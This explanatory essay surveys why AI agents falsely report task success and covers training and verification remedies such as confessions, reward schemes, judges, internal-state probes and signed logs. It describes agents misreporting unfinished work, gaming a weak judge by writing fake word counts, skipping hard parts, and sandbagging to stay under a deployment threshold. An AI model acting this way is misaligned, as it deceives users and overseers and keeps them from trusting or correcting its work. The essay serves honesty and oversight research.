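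Training can spread verbal habits that nobody wanted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) recounts a case at OpenAI in which a scoring model gave higher marks to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained on those scores began mentioning creatures, and OpenAI strengthened the habit by using some of their output to train further models. This did not require any model to reason about its grader.

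There is less direct evidence that agents claim success out of habit. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested embodied agents, which move around and handle objects, and found that many reported success after making no progress. This looks like a default way of ending the task, but the paper notes that the agents may instead have misjudged the situation, and its test can't tell which. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found false completion claims from every model at every level of performance, including in runs that passed in full. For one model, Sonnet, about half of the confirmed false claims had no concrete defect behind them. Typically, the agent said that all checks had passed when its own numbers were below the required level. A model that made false claims only to hide bad work would have little reason to make these.

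### Losing track of the work

Some misreports look like ordinary carelessness. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. But the user interface explicitly requested 100 results, so the new default had no effect. The study found 235 claims that overstated what the work had achieved. In 56 of them, an agent inferred a working result from an intermediate step or a limited check, and in 71, an agent promised behaviour under conditions that the code did not handle.

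Agents' reporting errors mostly favour the agent, while careless errors might be expected to go both ways. But this is weaker evidence against carelessness than it seems. Users are more likely to challenge a false claim of success than a false claim of failure, so false claims of success are probably overrepresented among known errors. Carelessness can also produce errors that lean towards success. An agent that writes its report from its plan, and not from the record of what it did, will list every step it intended to take, so forgotten steps produce only overclaims.

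Experiments that put agents under pressure are better evidence that carelessness doesn't fully explain false claims of success. Xu and colleagues asked an agent to fix a function in Tornado, a Python web framework. In one version, the prompt demanded immediate delivery and warned of a penalty for honestly reporting unmodified code. The agent still understood the defect, but it overstated how much it had finished. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models which cheated on its tasks showed awareness that users wouldn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked.

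The files in OverclaimBench all fit into the models' input at once, which rules out one innocent explanation, that the material was too long. A model could still have overlooked something in its input, because in long runs a few important facts are easy to miss among a lot of tool output.

### Greenblatt's account

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research combines several of these ideas in what he calls *apparent-success-seeking*. He thinks current models try to look successful on many kinds of task, sometimes at the expense of other aims. He bases this mainly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks, these models tended to skip the trickier parts, where it wasn't immediately clear whether the work was complete, then write long lists of what they had done, sometimes with check marks. When an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, they often called it a documented limitation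 or future work.

He thinks the main cause is poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. Training will favour skipping a difficult part without mentioning it if that scores better than attempting it and visibly failing. He also suspects that training penalised long runs or cut them off, because Opus 4.5 often declared itself finished just before it ran out of room in its context window.

Greenblatt describes a jumble of drives and shortcuts that did well in training, along with motivated reasoning. He doesn't think the models are pursuing a coherent hidden goal or sabotaging their users, and he had not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way.

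This explanation may be too charitable. A model trying to do whatever training would have rewarded would behave the same way, so there may be no need to assume "subconscious" drives. Believing that the grader rewards honesty should make a reward-seeking model report more honestly, with much less effect on a model acting from habit. The results for late o3 fit reward-seeking better, but nobody has published the same test on the Claude models that Greenblatt used.

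Others may find him too harsh. He accepts that in many of his examples, it is unclear whether the model was misaligned or just not good enough at the task. Opus 4.6 had fewer of these problems than Opus 4.5, partly because it could hold five times as much text, which suggests that some of them happen when a model runs out of room for text. A few false claims also don't help the model look successful. A chatbot that says it spent a weekend reading a book will convince nobody, and is more likely to be imitating how people write.

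Greenblatt also reports that when he asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted right away that it hadn't. He takes this as a sign that the model may already have known when it wrote its report. The question could equally have prompted it to check for the first time. Either way, the model had the information when it wrote the report.

### Hard tasks and easy tasks

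If false claims come from pressure to look successful, they should be most common on tasks that agents can't do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) supports this, since it found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks to finish them or appear to. But in Advani's personal-app data, agents reported a larger share of their failures as successes on easy tasks than on hard ones.

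The sources conflict partly because they count different things. METR's cheating rate is the share of apparently successful runs that involved cheating. If an agent passes 80 of 100 attempts honestly and 5 by cheating, its cheating rate is about 6%. On a harder task with 20 honest passes and the same 5 cheats, the rate is 20%, even though the agent cheats just as often. Advani's agents also ran on much older models.

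Another possibility is that most failures on easy tasks are ones the agent didn't notice, because it usually fixes the problems it does notice. Suppose 200 attempts go wrong at first, and the agent notices the problem in 140 of them. It can fix 90% of these on an easy task but only 20% on a hard one. It reports every unnoticed failure as a success, and hides half of the noticed failures it can't fix.

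| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that remain | 74 | 172 |
| Unnoticed failures reported as successes | 60 | 60 |
| Noticed failures reported as successes | 7 | 56 |
| Share of failures reported as successes | 91% | 67% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how both findings could be true. On the harder task, the agent hides eight times as many failures that it knows about, but it reports a smaller share of its failures as successes.

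Advani's counts of tool calls give this some support. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure, which suggests that the agents claiming success stopped early without checking. On the hardest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had worked for longer than those that admitted failure, making 51 calls compared with 34. These counts don't prove what the agents had noticed.

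### An experiment to separate the causes

*AgentDecept* (2026) comes closest to the right design. Each of its 477 tasks puts an agent under pressure, such as a corrupted file or a demand for good performance, and has a matching version without the pressure. If the agent misreports more under pressure, a constant rate of carelessness can't explain the difference. But the pressure may also distract the agent, or the agent may read the prompt as a request for a false report, so the comparison does not show which of the other causes explains the extra misreporting.

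A better experiment would combine a file review like those in OverclaimBench with the method Højmark and colleagues used to change agents' beliefs. Just before copies of the agent write their reports, the harness would show half of them a plain list of the files they hadn't opened. The other half would see an equally prominent but irrelevant list, such as file sizes, in case any extra message makes an agent more careful. Separately, the researchers would vary whether the copies believed the grader rewards completion or honesty.

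| Main cause | Effect of listing the unopened files | Effect of believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking the grader's approval | Small while the model believes that the grader rewards completion | Large fall in false claims |
| A habit of announcing success | Small | Small |
| Losing track of the work | Large fall in false claims | Small |

If both changes reduced false claims, more than one cause would be at work, which seems the likeliest result.

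Testing how the grader affects false claims requires training new models. Researchers could train three copies of one model on the same tasks, each with a different grader. The first grader would read only the final report, the second would check only the finished work, and the third would check the work and also score the report against the trace. If false claims arise mainly because the grader has access to only part of the evidence, the first copy should make by far the most of them on new tasks. If training produces false claims whenever the grader doesn't score the report's content, the second copy should make many too. Outsiders could run this experiment on an open model such as gpt-oss-120b, but only developers can check whether the result holds for the graders they use.

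## Training agents to admit failure

Developers can reward admissions of failure to counter graders that favour false claims of success. OpenAI has rewarded admissions in a second report that the model writes after its answer, and on tasks that no model could complete. Other researchers reward admissions in the main answer, or just ask for honesty in the prompt.

### How a confession works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) calls the second report a *confession*. The model first does the task and answers as usual. A system message, which comes from the developer's software and not from the user, then asks it to confess how well that answer met its instructions. The confession contains:

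- a list of the explicit and implicit instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have satisfied
- an analysis of whether it satisfied each one
- a list of uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.

During training, a separate reward model scores the confession on how complete its list is, how accurate its analysis is and how well it covers uncertainties. The main answer keeps the score from its own grader, even if the model admits in the confession that it cheated.

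Suppose the main grader gives a reward of 1 to the agent that opened 31 files and claimed to have reviewed all 40. If the agent then confesses that it left nine files unopened, it can earn another 1 and keep the first. An agent that gives up and admits it earns only the 1 for confessing. A principal can therefore use confessions to avoid the limit on how much it can reward admitting failure, because an agent that doesn't try still loses the task reward.

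### Why honesty might be the easiest strategy

If models can fool the grader of the main answer, they might also fool the judge of the confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, accept that this judge will make mistakes. They argue that honesty is still the "path of least resistance", for these reasons:

1. The confession's score depends only on honesty, so an admission can't lower any other score.
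2. An honest confession is easy to write. A model that rigged a test can show how it did so.
3. An honest confession is easy to check. The judge has to verify one stated fault, which is less work than searching the whole answer for faults.
4. Training favours whichever confession scores better on average.

In their example, a coding problem is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so training on the main answer favours the trick. Suppose a false denial would also fool the confession judge 50% of the time. Admitting the trick still earns a higher confession score on average if the judge accepts a true admission more than 50% of the time, which should be easy for a model that can point to the rigged test.

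This is the honesty condition from principal-agent theory, with no penalty for a caught lie. If the judge accepts 90% of true admissions, it needs to catch only 10% of false denials.

The argument is much weaker for subtle misconduct. Suppose the judge would catch a false denial only 2% of the time but would misunderstand and reject a true explanation 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.98 for denial and 0.90 for admission. The model might do better still by confessing to something trivial and leaving out the serious fault. Barak and colleagues expect confessions to work best when the misconduct is blatant and intentional, because evidence is easiest to produce in those cases.

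### A judge that was bad at counting

OpenAI tested the argument by using the same weak judge for the main answer and the confession. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence. One user wanted a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to exploit this by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its real length. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule.

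The confessions improved over the same period. In the chef example, the model listed the word counts as an objective it had missed and noted that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words. By the end of training, it confessed to nearly 100% of the times it broke the rule.

This is good evidence that a confession can stay honest when its judge is easy to fool. But a miscounted sentence is easy to check once someone has pointed it out, unlike many faults in an agent's work. OpenAI also didn't repeat the experiment without confession training, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. A model that learns to fake word counts may also get better at recognising that it has faked them.

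### Before and after training

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess, then tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as hacking tests and breaking instructions. Averaged across these evaluations, the model had a 4.4% chance of breaking an instruction and then failing to confess. This figure also counts answers with no violation, so the share of violations that went unconfessed is higher unless the model broke an instruction every time. For example, if it broke an instruction in half of its answers, it failed to confess to 8.8% of its violations.

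Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it significantly more likely to name a specific objective it had failed by misbehaving. Before training, it more often said it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because it already tended to say so or not to mention misbehaviour.

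The training seems to have made the model's reports more thorough rather than less deceptive. When the untrained model said it was unsure, it wasn't denying anything, and there is no sign that it was deliberately hiding its faults. The improvement is still useful, since "I left nine files unopened" helps a software team much more than "I may not have covered everything". But it doesn't show how well the training would work on a model with a reason to conceal what it did.

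*Spilling the Beans* (2025) used a simpler method, training models on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In each exchange, the model gave a right or wrong answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the model replied honestly. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the effect carried over to adversarial tests, where the models admitted to hidden objectives. This is some evidence that practice at admitting small factual errors can affect quite different kinds of admission, though the effect may not extend to task failures such as a skipped file.

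Confession training did not help on every test. In one test for *sandbagging*, or performing badly on purpose, the model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Confessions on this test appeared to get worse with training. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say that it did so to stay below the threshold.

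### What confessions miss

Almost all of the missed confessions in OpenAI's tests came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about the model's intentions, but less so for the person relying on its work, because an agent can't confess a mistake it doesn't know about. If an agent wrongly believes that it opened all 40 files it was given, both its report and its confession will be wrong.

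A confession can also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about, because its fixed format covers the objectives that the model lists and may leave out unrelated problems. Barak and colleagues think a model's written reasoning is better at revealing these. They also found that, in many cases, an automated monitor did worse with a confession than with the reasoning. However, confessions worked even when the model wrote no reasoning, so they might remain useful if future models reason in ways that people can't read.

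Confessions can also come too late to prevent harm. By the time an agent admits that it deleted the wrong database, the data may be gone. A confession is more useful before anyone acts on the work, as when a team learns about nine unopened files before the release.

The most serious limitation for the user is that the confession leaves the main report unchanged. The user still reads "I reviewed all the files", and the confession helps only if someone requests it and passes it on. A harness could request it automatically and display it beside the report, but the user would then have two accounts to read, and the main grader might still reward the false one.

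### Could an amnesty encourage misconduct?

A legal agent may have a duty to disclose its own wrongdoing, but a model in confession training is rewarded for doing so. In OpenAI's design, this reward shouldn't directly encourage misconduct. Cheating earns no more on the main task than it did before, and a model that truthfully reports following its instructions can score as well as one that truthfully admits it didn't.

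A judge that accepts true admissions more often than true statements of compliance could reward cheating. If it accepted 95% of the admissions and 85% of the statements of compliance, for example, a model that cheated and confessed would average 0.10 more on its confession than one that behaved well. OpenAI's design limits this risk by applying the confession's score only to the confession, so a good confession does not reinforce the cheating before it.

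Training the confession could still affect the answer indirectly, because the same parameters produce both. *Split Personality Training* notes that honesty training of this kind could in theory make a model worse at its tasks. Its method puts the honest reporter in an *adapter*, a small set of additional parameters. The developer switches the adapter off while the main model works, so training it can't change how the model does the task.

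There is little evidence on whether the amnesty encourages misconduct. OpenAI trained a control model without confessions, which is the right comparison, but didn't report in its announcement whether the model trained to confess misbehaved more often. The main answers got worse in the word-count experiment, but the weak judge is enough to explain that.

Withdrawing the amnesty for confessed cheating may be the greater danger. A developer who discovers cheating through a confession will be tempted to lower the main answer's score. The model would then lose task reward by confessing, and training would start to favour denials.

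### Training on impossible tasks

OpenAI has also rewarded admissions of failure in the main answer. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the company responded to o3's false claims about its own actions by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions. Any claim of success on such a task must be false, so the grader can reject it without examining the work.

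In OverclaimBench, GPT-5.6 models, which came out after OpenAI adopted this method, still misled the user in 205 of the 219 file reviews they left incomplete (93.6%). In 106 of those cases they falsely claimed to have completed the review, and in the other 99 they did not mention that it was incomplete.

This doesn't show that the training had no effect, because the same models might have been even worse without it, and nobody has tested that. It is also unclear how much of this training the GPT-5.6 models received. The tasks differ too, since nothing stopped the agents in OverclaimBench from opening every file. A model could learn to report a broken tool without learning to report that it had stopped early. Nearly half of the misleading reports were omissions, which a grader that penalised only false claims of success would have missed.

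The result does show that OpenAI's honesty training, whatever it included, did not make these models report unfinished work reliably. GPT-5 was also inconsistent in the tests by Guo and colleagues. To properly measure the effect of training on impossible tasks, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, include such tasks in only one copy's training, and then give both file reviews that they could finish.

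*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* expresses doubt that any narrow correction will be enough while the rest of training rewards the appearance of completion. It cites MacDiarmid and colleagues, who studied models that had become broadly misaligned after learning to hack rewards. Standard safety training fixed the models' behaviour on chat-like tests, but not on tests where they acted as agents.

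### Asking for honesty in the prompt

Principals can't retrain a model, but they can tell it to be honest. Guo and colleagues found that such an instruction cut misreporting from 63.8% to 25% for a DeepSeek model, from 83.3% to 50% for Kimi K2 and from 77.5% to 30% for GLM-4.5. The reductions are large, but not enough to make the agents reliable.

Requiring agents to report in a fixed format may work better than giving them a general instruction to disclose limitations. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed and the model could see the failure. They compared three conditions: an ordinary request for an accurate and helpful answer; an added instruction to disclose limitations and make no unsupported claims; and a required format with separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. Human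 reviewers scored all 3,600 responses.

| Prompt | False success | Invented details | Useful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Honesty instruction | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Required format | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The effect of the honesty instruction varied widely between models. It cut false successes from 34% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3. With the required format, no model exceeded 2%. The format came with its own wording and rules, so the experiment can't show which part made the difference.

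These results probably overstate how much the format would help in ordinary work. Most tasks took a single step, and every one involved a failure, so a model that always reported failure would have had no false successes. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether the format makes agents deny work they have done. The format also can't help an agent that hasn't noticed the problem.

Whether an agent admits a failure seems to depend heavily on whether it notices the failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that under a typical deployment prompt, a model never invented a value when a tool reported a server error or a timeout. When the tool reported success but withheld the value for lack of permission, the model invented one 45.3% of the time. This seems to conflict with the results of Guo and colleagues, whose agents often hid errors that their tools had reported. Pressure to answer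 may explain much of the difference. Many of Guo's tasks required an answer in a fixed format. In the first three models that Zhu and colleagues tested, false successes reached 85% when the prompt forced a choice but were close to zero when the prompt was neutral.

### Rewarding accuracy in the main report

Some graders, as Yang and colleagues put it, reward the report and not the work. The obvious remedy is to score the main report for accuracy, but the reward for admitting failure is hard to set.

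In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) set the reward at 1 for success, 0 for an error and an amount *c* between them for a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know". They first trained a small program to solve mazes, with an easily reached safe square as the fallback. When *c* was 0.1, the program stopped using the safe square. When *c* was 0.3 or above, it soon went there every time instead of trying to solve the maze.

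This happens because the program fails often early in training. If it solves 20% of mazes and *c* is 0.4, an attempt earns an average reward of 0.2 and the safe square gives 0.4, so training favours the safe square. Once the program almost never attempts a maze, it produces too few successes for training to reinforce.

Their solution, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with

(1 − *c*) log *p*ₛ + *c* log(1 − *p*ₑ)

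where *p*ₛ is the probability of success and *p*ₑ the probability of an error. The logarithm makes rare successes count for much more. Suppose *c* is 0.4 and the model succeeds 1% of the time and otherwise falls back. Raising its success rate to 2% adds only 0.006 to the average reward, but it adds about 0.42 to the new objective. Training therefore keeps pushing the model to solve the task.

On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. The model must have declined at least 73% of the problems, and at least a third of its answers were still wrong. The method teaches a model to admit that it can't solve a problem, and that admission is easier to grade than a long account of what the model did.

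In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a claim that a grader can't confirm, that a program is correct. Their models had to judge programs as "correct" or "buggy". A model could prove that a program was faulty by giving an input on which it failed, but no test could prove a program correct. Models therefore received a reward of *b* for every verdict of "correct", even on a faulty program, and *r* for a verdict of "buggy" with an input that proved the fault. If *p* is the probability that a model finds such an input for a faulty program, the model should remain honest about faulty programs when *pr* > *b*. For a model with *p* = 0.735, *r* has to be more than 1.36 times *b*.

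The rule held up well across two coding models, a set of logic problems and school mathematics. No run with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly every time. In some runs with a ratio slightly below 1, the model also stayed honest, because it got better at finding evidence before bluffing became dominant. But raising the reward too far caused the opposite error. When *pr*/*b* was 3, both coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

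A developer may be able to start with a generous reward and cut it later. On the harder logic problems, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio of 0.92. Models trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15% and had recovered to at most 47% after 160 training steps.

In one set of runs, the model's internal state still contained the right answer after the model had learned to bluff. *MCAIR* (2026) aims to use such internal representations to detect and correct false completion reports. It does not count a report as false if the agent clearly disclosed taking a shortcut.

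A grader for long agent tasks could use the trace to score the work and the report separately. In the 40-file review, it might award points equal to the fraction of files opened, plus 1 point if the report stated that fraction correctly. An agent that opened 31 files would earn 1.775 if it said so and 0.775 if it claimed to have opened all 40. An agent that opened all 40 and said so would earn 2. The grader would have to withhold the extra point from reports that didn't mention coverage, or training would favour vague reports.

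Such a grader can reward only the claims it can check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthful answers, which are correct, from honest ones, which give the agent's own best guess. Developers can reward truthful answers about things they observe, but the agent may still answer dishonestly in situations unlike its training. An agent that learns to count its opened files correctly might still exaggerate how carefully it read them.

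## Checking a report against evidence

Training and prompting reduce misreporting but don't eliminate it, so a principal who needs to know what happened has to compare the report with evidence. A few claims can't be verified from records of the work alone.

### A check of the 40-file review

Suppose the team also asked the agent to fix what it found, and the report reads: "I reviewed all 40 files and found two defects. I fixed both, and all tests pass. The rest of the code has no defects."

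The checker starts by splitting the report into claims that can be true or false separately. This report contains five: the agent reviewed 40 files, it found two real defects, it fixed both, the tests pass, and no other defects exist. The checker also compares the report with the original instruction, because checking the claims won't reveal what the report omits. If the team asked for a list of risky functions and the report doesn't mention one, the checker notes the omission.

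For each claim, the checker looks in the trace for the tool call that would support it and reads the result, because the call alone shows only that the agent tried. Here the trace contains successful reads of only 31 different files, which contradicts the claim to have reviewed all 40. The agent also ran the program on two inputs, one for each defect, and the program failed on both, so both defects are real. The agent made an edit for each defect and ran the tests with no failures, but it made the second edit after that run, so the run doesn't show that the delivered code passes.

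Next, the checker inspects the end state. One saved file contains its fix, but the other doesn't, because the agent later restored an old copy of that file while undoing something else. Anyone who stopped at the successful edit in the trace would have accepted the claim that the agent fixed both defects.

The evidence contradicts two claims, so the team knows that nine files and one fix remain. Two other claims are only unsupported. The team can settle the one about the tests by running them again, but no such simple check would settle the claim that the rest of the code has no defects.

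### What would settle each kind of claim

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "I read the file" | A read call whose result contains the whole file | Whether the agent noticed what mattered |
| "All tests pass" | A new run of the original tests on the delivered code | Whether the tests cover what the user needs |
| "I issued the refund" | The payment company's record, with the right amount and account | Whether the customer was entitled to it |
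| "I found no matching emails" | A search with the right terms and an empty result | Whether the emails are in another account |
| "No defects exist" | A proof that the code meets a complete specification for every possible input | Whether the specification matches what the user wanted |

A log can't prove the last claim because it records a limited number of actions, while the claim covers everything the code might ever do. Even a small function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take more than 580 years. Passing tests therefore can't prove the claim in practice, though a single failing input would refute it.

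Reading every line doesn't guarantee a complete report either. In OverclaimBench, agents that had read all the lines needed to spot a planted defect still failed to report it about one time in six.

### Language-model judges and word counts

Checking every report by hand takes too long for a company that runs thousands of agents, so many developers ask another language model to read each run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on the customer-service runs and compared them with a program that counts words.

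The comparison uses *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

The highest score for any judge under any prompt was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't see the agent's closing message. With the message included, it scored 0.58. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, which the agent never had, so a lack of information doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

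Confident wording misled the judges. Whatever the actual outcome, three of them rated runs as more complete, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the closing message used phrases such as "successfully" than when it admitted difficulty. A sentence like "your refund has been processed" looks like evidence because in ordinary text it usually follows a refund, but when an agent falsely reports success, that sentence is the claim that needs checking.

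The simpler program counts words and pairs of words in the closing message, giving less weight to those that are common across all messages. A standard classification algorithm then learns from labelled runs which counts go with false success. It scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. Advani had used certain phrases to identify the false successes, which might have made them easy for a word counter to spot, but hiding the 30 main trigger words barely changed the score.

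The program has an advantage because it learned from real outcomes in the same kind of work. It checks only whether the run resembles earlier false successes, not whether a refund exists. When Advani trained it on the airline and tested it on the shop, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.67, little better than the best judge. The two businesses use different words for different actions, so patterns learned from one work poorly on the other. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business brought a similar detector's score back up to between 0.79 and 0.83. Agents' wording also changes over time, and a program trained on runs from 2024 scored only about 0.7 on newer ones.

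Some of Advani's other comparisons make the judges look worse than they are. When each method flagged the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious, the word counter caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the word counter's runs and about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs would have caught only 22% of the false successes.

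On the personal-app runs, the best judge scored 0.54 at separating false successes from honest failures, and a detector based on sequences of actions scored 0.95. The agent had failed in both groups, so a perfect judge of whether it finished the task would score 0.5. The detector's high score isn't much use either, since the agent's own status message already shows which group a run belongs to.

The customer-service result is sounder, though newer judges may do better than the ones Advani tested. For now, a word counter trained on a company's own runs looks like a good way to choose which runs to inspect. It shouldn't be the final check, because about half of the runs it flagged were false alarms.

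### Tracing a claim back to its evidence

A person who inspects a flagged run still has to find the relevant steps in a long trace. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) turns the trace into a graph that a reviewer can follow backwards from a claim. An ordinary program first copies the messages, tool calls and results into fixed records. A language model then groups related records, such as a command and its output, and links the groups with labels such as "uses", "produces", "checked_by" and "supports".

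In one example, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. The first version of the function passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard with its own test, and ran the tests again. The final status message reported one passing run. The graph showed which run had tested which behaviour, so a reviewer could see how much the claim covered.

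Kim and colleagues demonstrate the system on two sessions but don't measure whether it helps reviewers catch more errors. The copied records are reliable, but a language model interprets how they are linked, so a "supports" link could be wrong for the same reasons a judge's verdict could be. Reviewers can open the original records behind each link, and would need to do so for any important claim. A graph of the 40-file review would also omit the nine unopened files, and the reviewer would notice this only by comparing the graph with a list of all 40.

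### Reading the model's internal state

*MCAIR* looks for signs of a false report inside the model that writes it. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an internal representation. The researchers recorded these numbers at every step of a run and combined those from the first step, the last few steps and the final report. They trained a simple classifier on the combined numbers to estimate the probability that the agent would falsely claim completion.

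On three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93. The best language-model judges reached 0.83 to 0.84 on the same runs, far above the scores in Advani's study. The tasks may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Most of the failures in these runs involved a missing or unreadable file, which leaves an error in the trace. An agent that forgets the second half of a customer's request may leave no error.

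The classifier can also trigger a warning before the agent finishes. When the estimated risk passed 50%, the harness prompted the agent to review its evidence and disclose any failed access or substitute source. Under a neutral prompt, these warnings reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of false reports from 73.6% to 16.4%. An instruction to be honest reduced the rate to 33.1% alone and to 9.8% with the warnings.

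These results may overstate how well the method detects false reporting itself. Every false report came from a run where the researchers had made the task impossible, while many of the truthful ones came from runs where everything worked. A classifier that detected only that something had gone wrong would therefore score quite well. A fairer test would compare false reports with honest admissions of the same failures.

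The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't have. The principal can learn from a high score that a report is suspect, but not which sentence is false, so someone still has to look at the trace.

### Records the agent cannot write

Checking a report against a trace works only if the trace is accurate. The harness normally writes the trace, but an agent with broad access to a computer might be able to edit the log file, and the company running the agent might have reasons to change the log.

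The simplest safeguard is to check the report against a record that someone else already keeps. If an agent reports a refund, the team can look it up in the payment company's system, where the agent can request refunds but can't change past records. The check takes a login and a minute, and it usually settles whether the refund happened.

A *hash chain* reveals changes to logs that the team or its supplier keeps. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes when the data changes. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering one entry breaks every later link. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Checking a chain is fast, and the prototype in *Soei* (2026) verified about 126,000 events a second. Someone who controls the entire log could still rebuild the chain from the altered entry onwards, so the latest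 hash should also be stored where that person can't change it.

A hash chain can't show that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly guarantees only the integrity of the events that reach the recorder. In the 40-file review, if the harness logs calls to its file-reading tool but not files printed from the command line, an agent that read all 40 files could appear to have read only 31, and the log would contradict a true report.

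A harness can also issue a signed receipt for each tool call. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes receipts that record the tool's name, the time, the number of results and hashes of the input and output. The harness signs them with a secret key that the model never sees. A checking program compares the agent's claims with the receipts. If an agent reports five emails from Alice and the receipt records three, the program flags the claim.

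Basu tested this on 1,800 invented scenarios, two-thirds of which contained a deliberate error. The program caught 94.2% of made-up tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. It also flagged 4% of the correct responses. In Advani's customer-service data, about 7% of success claims were false. If 7% of responses contained an error, roughly 63% of the program's warnings would be right. Real errors may be subtler than the planted ones. Anyone who holds the secret key can forge receipts, so the receipts protect a user against the model but not against the company that runs it.

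*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) addresses that problem by having the outside service sign the receipt. For example, when an agent asks a payment company for a refund, the company signs a record of the request and its response, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. Neither the agent nor its operator can forge the payment company's signature. Creating a 467-byte receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop.

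The main obstacle is adoption. Figuera says no services issue these receipts yet and they have little reason to start. Even if some did, an agent that never calls a participating service would leave no receipt, so its owner couldn't tell whether it did nothing or worked elsewhere. A dishonest service could also sign a false receipt, and the public log could return only some of the receipts it holds. The method wouldn't help with the 40-file review, because reading files on the team's own computer involves no outside service.

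Hardware attestation can help show that the harness is genuine. *AI Identity* (2026) describes processors with an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that protects a program and its data while the program runs. A separate security chip can record which software the machine loaded at startup. The owner can then check that the expected logging program was running, which makes its log more credible. But a genuine harness can still pass on a false report from the model.

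A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that a computation was correct without revealing all of its details. It can prove that a particular language model produced a particular output. Basu reports that one such system, zkAgent, takes minutes per query. Such a proof would expose a supplier that secretly used a cheaper model, but it would still be valid if the model's output were false.

| Record | What it proves if it is valid | Cost |
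|---|---|---|
| Payment company's own history | According to the company, the refund took place | A login and a lookup |
| Hash-chained log | Nobody has altered the recorded events since the last safely stored hash | Very little computing time |
| Receipt signed by the harness | The harness made this call and received this result | Under 15 milliseconds per response |
| Receipt signed by the service | The service attests to this request and response | About half a millisecond per call, once services adopt it |
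| Hardware attestation | The expected software ran on a protected machine | Suitable processors and a system for checking them |
| Zero-knowledge proof | This model produced this output | Minutes per query in one system |

None of these records proves that the agent did the work well. A signed receipt for reading a file doesn't show that the agent noticed a defect on line 200, and a record of a genuine refund doesn't show that the right customer received it. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) therefore reports whether a record is intact separately from whether it supports the claim. It also warns that receipts can retain sensitive material. Storing only hashes reduces this risk, but a checker then needs the original files to interpret the record.

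### Passing tests and failing software

"All tests pass" is one of the easiest claims to verify, but the software may not work even when the claim is true. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. Each task had a written specification and two sets of tests. The agents could see and run the first set, which checked each feature separately. The second set, hidden from the agents, checked combinations of the same features.

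For a database, the visible tests might select some rows, join two tables and group the results, each in a separate query. A hidden test would do all three in one query. The specification already required such combinations, so a program that met it would pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues measure the gap as

Δ = *s*ᵥ − *s*ₕ

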